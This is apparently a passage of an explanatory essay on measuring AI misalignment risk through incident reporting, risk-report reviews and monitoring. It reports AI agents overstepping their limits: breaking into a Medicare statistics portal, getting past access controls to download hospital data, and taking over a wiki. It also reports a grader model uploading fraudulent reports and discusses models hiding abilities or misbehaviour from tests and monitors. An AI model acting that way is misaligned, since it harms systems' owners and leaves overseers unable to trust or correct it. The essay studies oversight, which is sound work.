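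Claims about a model's safety can depend on one another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden ability and a 10% chance that it has severe hidden misalignment. If these are independent, the chance of both is 1%. But misalignment could lead a model to hide its abilities. If half of all misaligned models would have a dangerous hidden ability, the chance of both is 5%. One weakness in the tests, such as models recognising them, could also undermine both safety claims at once, much as one flood can disable two generators. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its analysis the possibilities that hidden abilities are stronger and test awareness is greater than it believes.

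METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

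Their reason for agreeing matters a lot, because limited ability is the one protection that will disappear as models improve. The review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

A reviewer who sees only documents can easily miss a safeguard that isn't running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself. Similarly, the design of Arkansas Nuclear One included flood barriers that nobody had installed, and inspectors discovered this by looking.

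METR had much better access for a second review, which covered the risk from AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that judgement because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

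### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released to parliament:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
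| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

The immediate harm was small. The government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). But the flaw let anyone give the server instructions without a password, and it stayed open for almost three months. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before telling the people who could fix it. Australia's security agencies hadn't noticed the break-in. After the warning, the government closed the portal and moved its data to safer systems.

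A legal deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within five days of recording the incident, its email would have been due by 17 August, more than three weeks before it was sent. But about two-thirds of the wait for the email had passed by the time OpenAI recorded the incident, and only better monitoring could have shortened that part. Someone also has to read the warning, and OpenAI sent it to an inbox for tips from the public, where it sat for about a day and a half.

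The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. The law defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an agent broke into a website but did little damage, the break-in might not meet that definition, although it could be a useful warning. Makers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, have separate reporting duties, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules for those systems to December 2027 or later.

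### What AI incident reports lack

Drug regulators have decades of practice with reports like these, and the comparison shows what AI is missing:

| | Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers, plus doctors and patients by choice | Developers under a few laws, for serious incidents; otherwise by choice |
| Common terms | A standard medical dictionary | None in general use |
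| Number of uses | Regulators often don't know | Developers know but rarely publish it in useful detail |
| Comparison group | Reports about all other drugs | No complete collection covering all developers |

OpenAI has gone further than the law generally requires. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six incident reports. By mid-October there were 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, but OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader didn't consistently mark this as a problem. In another, a model OpenAI used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its own findings.

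The details are useful to researchers, but nobody can calculate a rate from 19 cases. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of test and training runs, and it chooses which incidents to publish. It left out one in which its agents took over a German wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had revealed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the incident was similar to others it had already shared. Leaving out similar incidents may be sensible when choosing case studies, but it defeats the purpose of a reporting system. Drug regulators need similar cases because they detect harms through repeated reports of the same problem.

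Public databases use news stories to fill some of the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to label articles. One of its entries, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), concerns a company reorganisation that might make future incidents more likely. A count that includes such entries partly measures what journalists write about.

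Data from social media has the same weakness. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts that people had shared on X. Reports rose 4.9-fold in six months, but if people's use of agents grew about as much over that time, the risk per use might not have risen at all. The share of transcripts with incidents, about 0.4%, also doesn't measure how often models scheme, because people tend to share conversations that surprise them.

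### A reporting ratio for AI

An AI version of the drug regulators' reporting ratio would need a shared collection of reports from many developers, with agreed categories and exact model versions. It would also need a rule for what counts as one case. A drug report normally concerns one patient, but the wiki takeover could be counted as one incident or thousands.

Reports would also have to record what the model was doing. Suppose model A is sold mainly as a coding agent, and the harm in question is unauthorised access to a computer:

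| | Model A's reports | Other models' reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | 30 of 300 (10%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 5 |
| Coding agents only | 30 of 300 (10%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) | 1 |

Model A looks five times as bad as the others only because most chatbots never get a chance to break into anything.

Differences in how hard developers search for incidents would be harder to correct. If model A's developer searches its old records and finds 60 more break-ins, break-ins make up 90 of the model's 360 reports, or 25%. The ratio among coding agents rises to 2.5, and model A looks more dangerous because its developer searched more thoroughly. A model can also look safe because its developer never searches or because the model is good at hiding what it does. Developers also release new versions every few months, which leaves little time to collect enough reports about any one version.

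### Counting incidents in usage records

Developers can do better than a ratio, because they have records of both the incidents and the uses that went well. But it is hard to find rare incidents in so many records without having staff read everyone's conversations. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations without personal details and groups similar summaries. It hides groups that are too small in order to protect privacy, which makes it poor at spotting rare failures.

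OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find unknown misbehaviour from how users respond. This can catch misbehaviour nobody thought to test for, if users notice it. But a user may thank an agent for getting the figures they wanted without knowing that it broke into a website to get them.

OpenAI also has an automated monitor that reviews agents' reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity. When misbehaviour is rare, even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an agent misbehaves in one session in 100,000, and the monitor catches 90% of those sessions but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In ten million sessions, it would catch 90 real cases and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Developers can estimate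 how often the monitor misses misbehaviour by planting known cases, and how often it raises false alarms by including sessions they know to be harmless, as drug researchers do with negative controls.

AI developers can also assign models to users at random, which drug regulators can rarely do with a product once it is on sale. If a developer sends a random share of requests to the old model and the rest to the new one, differences between users can't explain a difference in behaviour. Suppose reviewers confirm 20 incidents in two million sessions with the old model and 40 in two million with the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, and a popular service could collect that many sessions quickly. The comparison works only if the monitor catches the same share of incidents from both models, so the developer would have to repeat the planted tests on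 each one. Otherwise, a new model that is better at hiding its misbehaviour could cause more incidents and still appear safer.
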